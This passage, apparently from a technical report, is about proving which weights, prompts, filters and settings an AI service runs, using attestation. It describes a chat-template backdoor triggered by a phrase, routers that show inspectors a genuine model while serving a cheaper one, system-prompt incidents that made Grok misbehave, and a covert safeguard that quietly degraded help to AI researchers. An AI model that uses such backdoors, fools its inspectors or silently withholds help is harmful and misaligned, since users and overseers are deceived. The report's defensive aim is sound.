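Without reproducible builds, a reviewer can read harmless source code while the servers run something slightly different. Hess and colleagues describe how this could have happened at Meta, where somebody compiled the virtual machine's start-up firmware by hand. That firmware checks the hashes of the files it loads next. An engineer could have secretly made it compare only the first 4 bytes of each hash instead of all 32, and included the change in a legitimate update. The altered firmware would have worked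 normally in tests, and its measurement would have gone into the public log with Meta's approval. The engineer would then have needed a malicious start-up file whose hash matched in those 4 bytes. Finding one takes about $2^{32}$ (4.3 billion) attempts, which an ordinary computer can easily make. Meta has since automated its builds and records where each program came from, but Hess and colleagues rate the problem as only partly resolved.

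Tinfoil has GitHub, the code-hosting site, build each release and record its measurement in Sigstore's public log. On each connection, the user's software only looks up that measurement, because rebuilding the release every time would be far too slow. Auditors rebuild a release now and then, and one honest auditor who gets a different result can warn everyone.

Some measured software has no public source code. CENSUS's *Challenging the boundaries of confidential computing for AI*, a security assessment of H100 GPUs in confidential virtual machines, found that the measurement covered start-up firmware whose source code was not available. A user can tell from the measurement whether that firmware has changed, but not what it does.

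### Which services prove the weights

Companies built most of these services to keep users' data secret, so they concentrate on proving which code handles the data. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), for example, describes publishing hashes of the company's server programs, but the servers check one another against internal reference values. Google plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence later. NCC Group (2025), which reviewed the system for Google, noted limits in its coverage of the attestation between the front servers and the model servers.

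Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) comes closer to proving which weights are running, because the virtual machines load only models whose hashes are in Meta's public log.

| Service | Does it prove the code? | Does it prove the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Tinfoil | Yes, with public source and reproducible builds | Yes, through a root hash in the measured configuration |
| Cohere Model Vault | Yes; the documentation describes public source and reproducible builds | The documented measurements do not mention them |
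| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Yes; devices accept only software that Apple has approved, and Apple publishes the programs | The announcement does not mention them |
| Google Private AI Compute | Partly; program hashes are public but the reference values are internal | The white paper does not mention them |
| Meta's WhatsApp Private Processing | Yes; phones accept only logged programs, which eligible researchers can examine | Partly; the models must match a logged hash but are private |

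Of the five, only Tinfoil documents a way for users to compare the weights with a hash that somebody outside the company can compute. An inspector with access to Meta's models could do the same for WhatsApp, but the phones would also have to accept only hashes the inspector approved. At present, they accept any model hash that is in the log, has a valid signature, and has not expired or been revoked.

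### Separate approval for software and weights

Approved reference values go out of date quickly because the *serving stack* (all the software that turns a request into an answer) needs frequent security patches. New weights appear less often. If one hash covers both, the inspector cannot tell from a new hash which has changed. If each has its own hash, a new release of the serving stack needs a new reference value but no new inspection of the weights.

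In a hypothetical year, the operator of the 140 GB model makes 30 stack releases and 4 weight releases, never both at once. Inspecting new weights takes 15 working days. Reviewing the changes to a stack, rebuilding it and publishing its measurement takes one day.

| | Separate values | One combined value |
|---|---|---|
| Full inspections | 4 | 34 |
| Stack reviews | 30 | Included |
| Working days | $4 \times 15 + 30 \times 1 = 90$ | $34 \times 15 = 510$ |

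The 30 stack values and 4 weight values also cover all 120 combinations. However, some stack updates change the answers the same weights produce, so the inspector should run a short set of tests on each new stack. If new weights have been tested only with recent stacks, the inspector should approve specific pairs of weights and stacks.

Tinfoil's system keeps the two values separate in its configuration file but combines them in the measurement. A feature still in beta lets a user accept any current release from a repository, but the user would then not notice a change in weights. The user can also *pin* one exact release by its hash, but would have to replace that pin 34 times in the invented year. An inspector could do this work for users with a program that reads the root hash in each new release's configuration file, confirms that it belongs to inspected weights, and adds the release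 to a list.

### Lists of approved hashes

The inspector can publish one signed list containing the set $S$ of approved stack measurements, the set $W$ of approved weight hashes, and the lowest acceptable firmware versions. Each edition has a number and an expiry time. The user's software accepts a server with measurement $m$ and weight hash $w$ only if

$$m \in S, \quad w \in W, \quad \text{now} < \text{expiry}, \quad \text{edition} \geq \text{last edition seen}.$$

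The last two conditions guard against *rollback*, in which the operator returns to a version that the inspector has withdrawn. Suppose somebody finds a flaw in stack release 12 that lets the machine's owner swap the weights after loading. The operator publishes release 13 but keeps some servers on release 12 and exploits the flaw. Those servers still produce genuine, fresh reports, and release 12 is still in the public log because nobody can delete entries. Only the inspector's new list excludes release 12, so the operator must not be able to give users an old list. Phones running WhatsApp originally had no defence against rollback, because logged versions never expired.

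Meta now sets a lifetime of weeks for the basic virtual machine and months for models. Months would be far too long for a model that an inspector had found to be dangerous, so Meta also maintains a list of revoked items. It publishes a new edition every 3 hours, and each edition's signature expires after 24 hours. If Meta revoked a model just after publishing an edition, an attacker could keep showing that edition for almost a day before phones refused to connect. In Tinfoil's beta system, each release needs a recent signed confirmation that it is still current. By default, the confirmation can be up to seven days old, so a withdrawn release could remain usable for that long.

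A shorter limit closes the gap sooner, but a brief failure at the publisher can then cut off every user. Meta controls its own revocation list, but the operator of an inspected model should not, because it could decline to revoke anything.

Checking expiry times also requires a trustworthy clock. The user's device has one, but a TEE checking another TEE might get the time from the operator's machine. Meta's virtual machines obtain an authenticated time when they start and then count from it with a hardware timer that the operator cannot adjust. Each phone also sends its own time and minimum firmware versions, and the server uses the later time and the higher versions.

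If the inspector needs several days to review an urgent patch, users must either stay on software with a known flaw or accept software that nobody outside the company has examined. Meta sometimes withholds a new program from researchers, typically for up to 90 days, because it contains fixes for flaws that are not yet public. Hess and colleagues recommend a fixed maximum delay and an independent reviewer who examines such changes in confidence and publishes a verdict. The model's inspector could be that reviewer.

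### Two versions at once

An operator with many servers can't update them all at once. Meta starts new virtual machines with the new software, directs new traffic to them, and then shuts down the old ones, so both versions answer users for a while. If the inspector's list contains only one of the versions during that time, the user's software will reject servers running the other.

The inspector therefore has to approve the new version before the rollout begins and withdraw approval of the old one at an announced deadline. For a routine stack update, keeping both versions approved for a few days does little harm. When the update fixes a flaw that the operator could exploit, the overlap should last only hours, even if some users lose service.

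New weights need more care, because the old and new models may behave differently even if both have passed inspection. WhatsApp's servers keep no record of a conversation, so the phone sends the whole history with every request. A similar service could switch models partway through a conversation. The user's software should save the weight hash with each answer and let users who depend on particular findings require one hash until its deadline.

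## System prompts, chat templates and tools that the weight hash does not cover

A user's software can confirm that a server runs the inspected weights and still receive answers that the inspector would not have expected. A language model responds to everything in its input, and the user's question is often a small part of it. The operator supplies the rest, such as standing instructions, search results and tool descriptions, and may also run filters that block questions or answers. The *serving configuration*, the settings and text that a model receives when it runs, includes all of this as well as sampling settings and routing rules.

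### System prompts

Three times in 2025, a change to the system prompt altered how Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answered users. Fortune (2025) reported that in February an employee added an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users found the instruction because xAI let them read Grok's prompts, and xAI then removed it.

Somebody changed the prompt again at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. According to an xAI statement quoted by VentureBeat, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that whoever made the edit bypassed xAI's review process. xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub from then on.

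The third and worst change came at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, when an update to code upstream of Grok added old instructions to its input. Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and xAI disabled it after 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the company's explanation. After experiments that included removing parts of the instructions, xAI blamed three lines: not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the post being answered, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. A reviewer could easily have approved the last two, but xAI concluded that the three lines had led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce hateful posts in the same thread.

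xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model", in words that Wccftech quotes. If so, the hash of the weights was the same before, during and after the incident. Outsiders had to take xAI's word for this. An attestation report with the weight hash could have backed it up, but would not have revealed the added instructions.

The programmer Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about political correctness was missing from xAI's published prompt history, which xAI updated by hand. Asking the model for its prompt is no more reliable. Willison first relayed a claim that a newer version of Grok was hiding its prompt, then added that this might be a display bug, or that the model might have found another version's prompt by searching the web.

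Smaller changes can also affect a model's performance. On 16 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic told Claude Code, its programming assistant, to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually at most 100 in a final response. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. After users complained, Anthropic ran broader evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. The company withdrew the instruction four days after adding it.

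Customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API saw no change, because the instruction was part of Claude Code. An attestation from the model's server would not have revealed the instruction, since the server received it as ordinary input from an application. A system prompt is easy to hash, but attesting to it also requires that the program that inserts it run inside a TEE and be covered by the launch measurement $m$.

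### Chat templates

The chat template is a small program that formats the conversation for the model on every request. It can add text that the user never sees.

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studied models redistributed by a third party with an altered chat template but unchanged weights. When a chosen phrase appeared in the user's message, the template added hidden instructions. Across 18 models, the phrase cut average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15%. Without it, the models showed no measurable change.

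An inspector who only tested the model's answers would probably miss this change, because the tests would be unlikely to contain the phrase. Hugging Face's automated security scans also missed it. An inspector could find it by reading the template, but it took fewer than ten lines, and templates may run to hundreds. Comparing the template with the developer's original is quicker. Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, but only 3,130 distinct templates, so a few reviewers could plausibly read them all and publish hashes of the harmless ones.

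A chat template can be hashed in full. GGUF stores it in the same file as the weights, so a hash of the file covers both. A hash of only the tensors survives repackaging but doesn't cover the template, which then needs its own hash. The serving software must also refuse any template that the operator supplies from elsewhere.

### Retrieved documents and memory

Many services search for documents and add them to the model's input. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) reported in July that the new Grok 4 frequently looked up Musk's positions before responding. According to xAI's explanation, reported in The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), when users asked what the model "thought" about a subject, it inferred that it should agree with Musk or the company and searched for Musk's posts. xAI then changed the system prompt.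 Before that change, an answer could depend on something Musk posted after an inspection, which the inspector could not have tested.

Memory is text that a service saves and later gives back to the model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that letting the model keep notes in files improved its play in the card game Slay the Spire three times more than it did for an older model, Opus 4.8. An inspector who tests a model without memory may therefore underestimate it. Losing text also changes behaviour. Between 26 March and 10 April 2026, a bug in Claude Code kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour, and users found Claude forgetful and repetitive.

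Software can hash a fixed collection of documents in advance. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* builds a Merkle tree over a private database and signs the root hash together with the number of records the model has read. The model reads every record for each batch of questions to hide which ones were relevant from observers, but this becomes prohibitively slow above about 100,000 records. If this secrecy is unnecessary, the server can read only the records it needs and check each against the root hash, much as dm-verity checks disk blocks. The results of a live web search cannot be hashed and approved in advance, so the server can only record them.

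### Tool definitions and permissions

A tool is a program that the model can call, for instance to search the web, send an email or run code. The model reads a definition of each tool, with its name, purpose and parameters, and writes a request to use it. The surrounding software checks the operator's permissions, then carries out the request or refuses it. A model that can run any command on a company's servers poses very different risks from a model with the same weights that can only use a calculator.

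In June 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 a set of protein-design tools and let it work without human help. It chose binding sites, ran the design programs, recovered from failures and produced strong drug candidates for nine of the 14 target proteins. Anthropic did not report a comparison without the tools, so their contribution is unclear. But the model itself outputs only text, and an inspector using a chat window would not have seen it run a design program.

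Tool definitions and permissions are fixed text, so they can be hashed like a system prompt. The hash does not cover the program that carries out the tool call if that program runs on someone else's server.

### Filters on input and output

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different filters. Fable 5, the public version, launched with separate AI systems called classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When one triggers, Opus 4.8 answers instead, or the service blocks the request. Vetted users of Mythos 5 get the model without the cybersecurity filters. In Anthropic's tests, the filters kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cybersecurity tasks.

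If Anthropic serves Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from the same files, their weight hashes are identical, and a user cannot tell from the hash which product is answering. Inspection findings therefore have to name the filters as well as the weights. Anthropic's system card, its published record of tests on both products, does this by stating which one each evaluation used. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several outside organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because its filters refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

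Users could at least see those filters. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card on a hidden safeguard. Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective on requests about developing frontier language models, without telling the user. The methods included modifying the prompt, applying small adapters, and using *steering vectors*, lists of numbers that software adds to a model's internal values as it runs. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. A day later, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reported that the company had apologised and would make the safeguard visible.

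A company can change a model's behaviour with added text, adapters or steering vectors without altering the base weight files. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, points out that a company could aim such interventions at one political party or one person, and that they are much easier to hide than a change in training. It proposes that companies publish a "system spec" describing how the whole system behaves, and expects outside verification to follow later. To rule out these interventions, the measured serving software has to reject unapproved text, adapters and steering vectors.

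A filter can be measured like any other program if it runs inside a TEE. The hash should cover its code, settings and any weights. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* runs a second model that checks each answer for private information, and signs the verdict together with the checking model's identity. On short questions about a document, the check took 8.6 seconds and the answer took 1.9 to 3.2 seconds.

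### Adding the configuration to the attestation report

The remedy is a second manifest, for the configuration. It works much like the one for the model's files:

1. The operator writes the system prompt, chat template, tool definitions, permissions and filter settings into one file in canonical form.
2. The inspector tests the weights under that configuration and publishes the file's hash, $c$, next to the root hash of the weights.
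3. When the server starts, measured software reads the file, adds $c$ to the append-only register, and applies those settings and no others.
4. The user's software accepts the server only if the inspector approved this $c$ together with these weights.

The manifest has to list what is absent as well as what is present. If it merely omits adapters, the operator can add one without contradicting it, so it should state that there are none. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) addresses a similar problem in signing requests to language models and their answers. The user's software can name the fields it wants to protect, and the hash also records which of them were missing, so an intermediary cannot add a missing field without detection.

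| Entry | What the manifest can fix | What can still vary under the same hash |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The text, and rules for filling any blanks | The contents of the blanks |
| Chat template | The whole program | The text it adds, if it contains conditions |
| Retrieval | The search program and the root hash of a fixed database | The contents of live sources |
| Tools | Definitions, permissions and network addresses | The programs behind those addresses, and their replies |
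| Filters | Code, weights and thresholds | The behaviour of any filter that runs on an outside server |

For the entries that vary, the server can also sign what it used for each answer. In simplified form, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* signs

$$\mathrm{Sign}_k\big(H(\pi, x, M, y),\, n\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the system prompt, $x$ the inputs, $M$ the model, $y$ the answer and $n$ the nonce. In its experiments, hashing and signing added less than 0.2% to the running time, apart from about a minute at startup to hash a model with 7 to 9 billion weights. Cost is therefore no obstacle to including the prompt.

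### Prompts that are secret or keep changing

Many operators treat their prompts as trade secrets. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* assumes that the owner of a secret prompt publishes a commitment, which anyone can compare with the hash in the signed statement. Users still cannot read the prompt, but an inspector can read it in confidence, test the model with it and sign the commitment.

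Prompts also vary by user and by day. Suppose an operator's prompt includes the date, one of three subscription plans and one of five languages. That makes $365 \times 3 \times 5 = 5{,}475$ different prompts over a year, each with its own hash. The manifest can instead contain one text with three blanks and the permitted values for each, and measured software can fill them in. The inspector then approves a single hash after testing every plan and language with a few dates.

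This doesn't work if one of the blanks accepts free text, such as "notes about this customer", because the operator could write any instruction there. If the notes are the user's own saved memory, the server can show them to the user, whose software can hash the complete prompt and compare the result with the signed statement. If the rest of the prompt is secret, the user's software can't do this, but it can still check the notes if measured software signs a separate hash of them.

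Showing every user the same hash does not guarantee equal treatment either, because an approved template or filter can contain a rule that treats one group of users differently. Somebody has to read the file to find such a rule.

Operators also rewrite their system prompts often. Willison notes that Anthropic recently cut Claude Code's system prompt by 80%. An inspector who takes two weeks to test each version will delay a product that changes every few days.

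### Text that comes from outside the server

Measured software can control which outside services it contacts and check their certificates, so that the operator cannot impersonate them. It can also hash each reply and include the hash in the signed record of the answer. Together, these steps show which service replied and what the model received, but not whether the reply was true or whether the service would send the same reply again. The record may also be accurate even when a web page contains hostile instructions for the model.

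Text can also change on its way to the server. If a reseller's gateway rewrites prompts before passing them on, the model's TEE receives only the rewritten version. In Guan's design, each trusted intermediary signs a receipt linking the hash of the request it received to the hash of the request it sent. A user can follow the receipts to find out who changed the request. Guan states that the receipts do not prove that there were no hidden prompts, retrieval or policy systems, or that an accepted change to the output was reasonable.

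### An approved prompt may still be unsafe

If Grok's servers had reported a configuration hash $c$, its value would have changed shortly after 11 p.m. on 7 July 2025, and software that accepted only approved configurations would have refused to connect. This assumes that the measured system included the code that added the old instructions.

But xAI called the instructions "deprecated", which suggests that it had used them before. If an inspector had approved them at the time, every check would have passed and Grok could have behaved just as badly. An inspector still has to test whether the model is safe under an approved prompt, and the three lines that xAI blamed show how hard this is to judge by reading alone.

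Instructions interact, so an inspector would have to test the whole configuration with the weights rather than each instruction separately. Anthropic found that its limit on word counts had harmed Claude Code "in combination with other prompt changes". It now runs a broad set of evaluations on each affected model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a working system that attests to one part of the configuration. A guardrail is a filter that checks what an AI agent reads, writes or does. Developers of agents often advertise one, and users cannot tell whether it runs. The system lets a developer prove that it does while keeping the agent private:

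1. The developer puts a public guardrail inside a public wrapper program, which handles all of the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls.
2. The TEE loads the wrapper and measures it, giving $m$.
3. The wrapper then loads the private agent, including its system prompt. The measurement does not cover this.
4. For each question $x$, the guarded agent produces a response $y$, and the TEE signs $m$ together with $H(x, y)$.
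5. The user compares $m$ with the value for the public code, recomputes the hash and checks the signature.

Jin and colleagues tested this in one of Amazon's enclaves with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and chat on messaging platforms. They simulated attacks that changed a line of the guardrail's code, a byte of the attestation, or the response itself. Verification caught all 210 attempts.

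They tried two guardrails. Llama Guard 3 classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki checks factual claims by searching the web. Running in the enclave made each step 25% to 38% slower:

| Step | In the enclave | Without a TEE | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.55 s | 0.42 s | 30% |
| Agent's response in that test | 2.83 s | 2.05 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 20.4 s | 16.0 s | 28% |
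| Agent's response in that test | 2.41 s | 1.93 s | 25% |

Times varied a lot between requests, so the percentages are rough. Producing an attestation took another tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The enclave required a larger machine that cost about 18 times as much per hour, though 19 cents an hour is still cheap.

The agent's language model, GPT-5.1, and Llama Guard 3 both ran on outside servers, which the wrapper reached through a programming interface. The attestation therefore proves that the public code sent the text to a named filter service and applied the result, but it does not identify the weights the service used. Jin and colleagues say the wrapper can check the service's certificate, and they leave the user to decide whether to trust the service.

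In the demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, the signed data also left out the user's question, so a developer could present a genuine attested answer to one question as the answer to another.

Even a guardrail that runs correctly may be inaccurate. On a public set of conversations, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe items, and 41% of the items it flagged were safe. Because the guardrail is public, a malicious developer can practise against it until harmful answers get through. The private agent might also bypass the guardrail by running commands inside the enclave. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer load only prompts, with no executable code, and recommend that users insist on guardrails the community has tested. They conclude that proof-of-guardrail "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety".

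This system does not cover the weights or the system prompt, which are the parts the inspector most needs to hold constant. An operator could cover them by running the model and the filter inside measured TEEs and including both, along with the prompt, in what the inspector approves. The 140 GB model would then need GPUs in confidential mode rather than a small enclave, and the filter would need some of the GPUs' memory.

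## Routers, sampling settings and serving software that change answers from the same weights

An operator can keep the same weights, prompt and filters and still give users answers that the inspector's tests did not cover. A router may send the question to a different server or model. Sampling settings affect which words the server picks from the model's probabilities, and the inference engine may get the arithmetic wrong.

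### Routers and fallback models

A *router* is a program that determines where each request goes. The simplest kind, a *load balancer*, spreads requests over servers that are supposed to be identical. Other routers send requests to different models depending on what each request contains.

Claude Fable 5 has had a router of the second kind since its launch in June 2026, when its filters sent flagged requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, flagged requests about biology and chemistry, and some about developing frontier language models, now go to Opus 5, while those about offensive hacking still go to Opus 4.8. The filters check everything the model reads, including web pages and saved memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch.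 Anthropic's apps notify the user of the switch, and Opus then answers the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. API developers get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback.

Anthropic also added a new classifier when it redeployed Fable 5, and acknowledged that the classifier flagged harmless coding requests more often. The share of Fable customers' questions that Opus answers can therefore change while Fable's weights stay the same.

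OpenAI relied heavily on routing when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Fortune (2025) described a router that switched between several variants, some built for speed and others for longer reasoning. In September the company began testing a second kind of switch, for conversations on sensitive and emotional topics. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Nick Turley as saying that the router chose the model separately for each message and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

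ChatGPT now switches between models less often. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reported in August that one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken over both quick replies and longer reasoning for paying subscribers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, the fast mode on the Plus and Pro plans no longer switches to longer reasoning automatically. ChatGPT can still change models for safety, or when a subscriber reaches a usage limit. For example, a subscriber on the $200 plan who uses up the weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro automatically gets GPT-5.6 at a medium reasoning level. For business customers, the model behind the "Instant" label can also change as newer ones come out, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*.

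Safety routers can also mislead an inspector. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how its programming tool, Codex, rerouted suspected hacking from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. At first OpenAI rerouted whole accounts, so two people could send the same request and reach different models. Such a router is likely to flag an inspector who probes for hacking skills, and the inspector may then test the weaker model. OpenAI shows the responding model in its request logs, but an inspector has to check the logs and trust them.

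### A hundred attested servers and ten others

An attestation report describes only the server that produced it. Suppose the operator of the 140 GB model has 110 servers. A hundred run the inspected weights and produce reports that prove it, while the other ten run a cheaper model and produce no reports. If a load balancer spreads requests evenly, about 9% of them go to unattested servers.

A user is safe if their software verifies every connection. The software rejects connections to the ten unattested servers and tries again, needing 1.1 attempts on average. Retrying takes a little time, but the unattested servers never receive the user's question.

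The inspector may want to know whether every user of the service gets the inspected model. A hundred valid reports can't establish this, because the operator could be running ten other servers that none of the reports cover. Apple's and Meta's public ledgers of authorised machines can't establish it either, because an operator can leave a machine off the ledger and still send it traffic from people who never check.

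The inspector could connect repeatedly and see what turns up. With random routing, the chance of reaching at least one unattested server in $n$ separate connections is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{10}{11}\right)^n,$$

which passes 95% at 32 connections. But the operator can send every connection that requests a report to one of the hundred good servers, and then the inspector will never find the others. Cai and colleagues describe a similar trick against tests that use known questions: the provider recognises the questions, answers them with the genuine model, and uses a cheaper one for everything else.

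### Keeping requests away from unapproved servers

One remedy is to encrypt each request so that only a server running the approved model can read it. Microsoft encrypts the prompt separately, inside the ordinary encrypted connection. Its *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing* calls ending the connection inside the TEE impractical for large services, because their load balancers need to end it themselves. According to Microsoft's *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing Preview*, the load balancer sees only ciphertext, and servers get the private key from a key service by presenting attestation evidence. In Apple's system, according to the security company IronCore Labs, the load balancer gives the user's device a list of available servers with their public keys, and the device encrypts the request to the server it chooses.

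In the example, the operator could still send an encrypted request to one of the ten unattested servers, but that server could not decrypt it. If servers share a key, this protection depends on the key service's rules for releasing the key. If the rules require only approved serving software, a server running that software with the wrong weights also gets the key, so the rules must also require the inspected weight hash. Whoever runs the key service could relax the rules later, so the user's software has to check the key service as well. Microsoft's design includes this check.

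Encryption also prevents an outside router from choosing a model by topic, because the router can't read the question. A service with fallbacks like Fable's would have to run its filters inside a TEE.

The other remedy is to measure the router itself, as Tinfoil does with its front server. An inspector can read the measured code to learn which requests go to which model. If a service has a fallback model, the inspector has to approve both models and the filter that chooses between them. Each signed answer should also identify the model that produced it.

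Prem, another company that sells confidential AI services, provides client software that attests a model's servers and then sends a session number with the request, so that the platform can associate the request with the attested path. Prem warns that this does not prove every detail of scheduling or load balancing.

Neither remedy covers people whose requests go through a different router. For example, an operator could run a measured router for its business customers and an ordinary one for its free app. The inspector can partly close this gap by requiring that the private key for the service's web address exist only inside measured routers. Browsers would then reject any other server at that address unless it had a second certificate, which should appear in the public certificate logs. The inspector could then vouch for all ordinary browser traffic to that address, but would still know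 nothing about the operator's other addresses.

### Temperature and top-p

Once a request has reached the right model, the engine still has to turn the model's probabilities into words, which it does by drawing one token at a time at random. *Temperature* controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature $T$, a token with original probability $p_i$ gets

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

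Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and they are not. The model might begin its answer with one of four words:

| First word | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No | 70% | 91.0% |
| Ask | 20% | 7.4% |
| Yes | 9% | 1.5% |
| Perhaps | 1% | 0.02% |

At temperature 1 the probabilities stay as they are. At 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the engine squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%. This makes the dangerous "Yes" about six times rarer. An inspector who asks the question 50 times has a 47% chance of never seeing it at temperature 0.5, compared with less than 1% at temperature 1. At temperature 0 the engine always takes the most likely token, so the inspector would never get a "Yes".

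*Top-p* removes unlikely tokens before the draw. The engine adds up probabilities, starting with the most probable token, until the total reaches the threshold $p$, and discards the rest. In the left-hand column, a threshold of 0.85 keeps only "No" and "Ask". Raising it to 0.95 also keeps "Yes", which then has a probability of 9.1%. A small change in this setting can therefore make the model give an answer that it would otherwise never give. *Top-k* instead keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens.

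### Output limits and reasoning budgets

An output limit stops the answer after a set number of tokens. If the model tends to give a dose first and a warning last, a short limit cuts off the warning. An input limit can also remove instructions the model still needs if the engine discards old text to make room. Tinfoil raises the possibility that some hosts shorten the context window, the amount of text a model can take in, when traffic is heavy.

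Many models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. A *reasoning budget* limits its length, and companies usually offer it as a choice of "thinking" or "effort" levels. A company can change a level's budget without changing its name. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that on 10 January 2026 the company shortened two of GPT-5.2's thinking levels because users seemed to prefer faster replies. It also shortened a third level, Extended, by mistake and did not restore it until 4 February. OpenAI says that it adjusts its default thinking times periodically.

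An inspector who tests a model only at its highest effort level can't assume that it is weaker at the others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 first stated that the model did best at maximum effort on Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Two days later, Anthropic corrected this to high effort, a lower level.

Published results are starting to include these settings. *Behold Mythos!* cites a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis that put Fable 5 four points ahead of the next-best model and listed its entry as "max effort with fallback to Claude Opus 4.8". An inspection report needs to describe the settings in at least this much detail.

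### Which settings to fix and which to test across a range

Users have good reasons to change some of these settings. A programmer may want a low temperature, and a novelist a high one. When Cai and colleagues surveyed 11 providers in March 2025, seven gave customers full control over the usual sampling settings and the other four gave partial control. An inspector who approved only a single temperature would make the service less useful, so it is better to approve a range and test across it:

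| Setting | Who should choose it | What the inspection should do |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature and top-p | The user, within limits | Test the defaults and both ends of the range |
| Reasoning level | The user, from a list | Test every level, and fix the budget behind each name |
| Output limit | The user, up to a maximum | Test the default and a short limit |
| Input length, and how the engine shortens long inputs | The operator | Fix it, and test inputs near the limit |
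| Number format used for the arithmetic | The operator | Fix it |
| Routing and fallback rules | The operator | Fix them, and test every model they can select |

Settings also interact. Five reasoning levels, three temperatures, two values of top-p and two output limits make 60 combinations. One practical compromise is to run the full inspection at the defaults and a short set of the most important tests at the other 59.

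The allowed ranges for sampling settings belong in the configuration manifest, next to the system prompt, and the measured software must reject values outside them. The server should also include the values it used in the signed record of each answer. The user's software can then compare them with the values it requested, and someone who later investigates a bad answer can repeat the question with the same settings.

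### How the inference engine can change an answer

The engine can carry out the model's arithmetic in several legitimate ways. The first choice is the *number format*. An engine can read 16-bit weights from the verified disk and round them to 8 bits as it loads them into GPU memory. Every file then matches the inspector's root hash, but the server is running a quantised copy, which raises doubts about its safeguards. The manifest therefore has to record the format the engine computes in as well as the format of the files.

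*Batching* has subtler effects. An engine processes many users' requests together to keep the GPU busy, and the size of the batch can alter the order in which it adds numbers. With rounding, the order matters. In bf16, a common 16-bit format, whole numbers from 256 to 512 come in steps of 2. If the engine adds 256 + 1 and rounds, it gets 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. If it adds 1 + 1 first, it gets 258. Real discrepancies are usually tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely they can reverse the order, and every later word then follows from a different beginning. The same question can therefore get different answers even at temperature 0, depending on how busy the server is. (This also makes it hard to check an answer by recomputing it.)

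*Speculative decoding* adds a second model. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them all at once, which is faster than generating them one by one. If the draft model gives a token probability $q$ and the main model gives it $p$, the engine accepts the proposal with probability

$$\min\!\left(1, \frac{p}{q}\right).$$

If the engine rejects the draft model's proposal, it draws a replacement from the tokens that the draft model rated less likely than the main model did. Suppose the draft model proposes the dangerous "Yes" 30% of the time and the main model gives it 9%. The engine accepts 30% of these proposals, so "Yes" appears in $0.3 \times 0.3 = 9\%$ of answers, the same rate as the main model alone. Done correctly, the method changes only the speed. An engine that accepts proposals too readily, whether by mistake or to save time, would push the figure towards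 30% without any change to the main model's weights.

### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

A company can serve its model incorrectly without meaning to. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains why some users found Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. The company blames three separate faults in its infrastructure and says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

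The first was in the routing. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for an upcoming version with a context window of one million tokens. A routine change to the load balancer on 29 August made this much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Some were affected much more than others because the routing was "sticky", meaning follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first.

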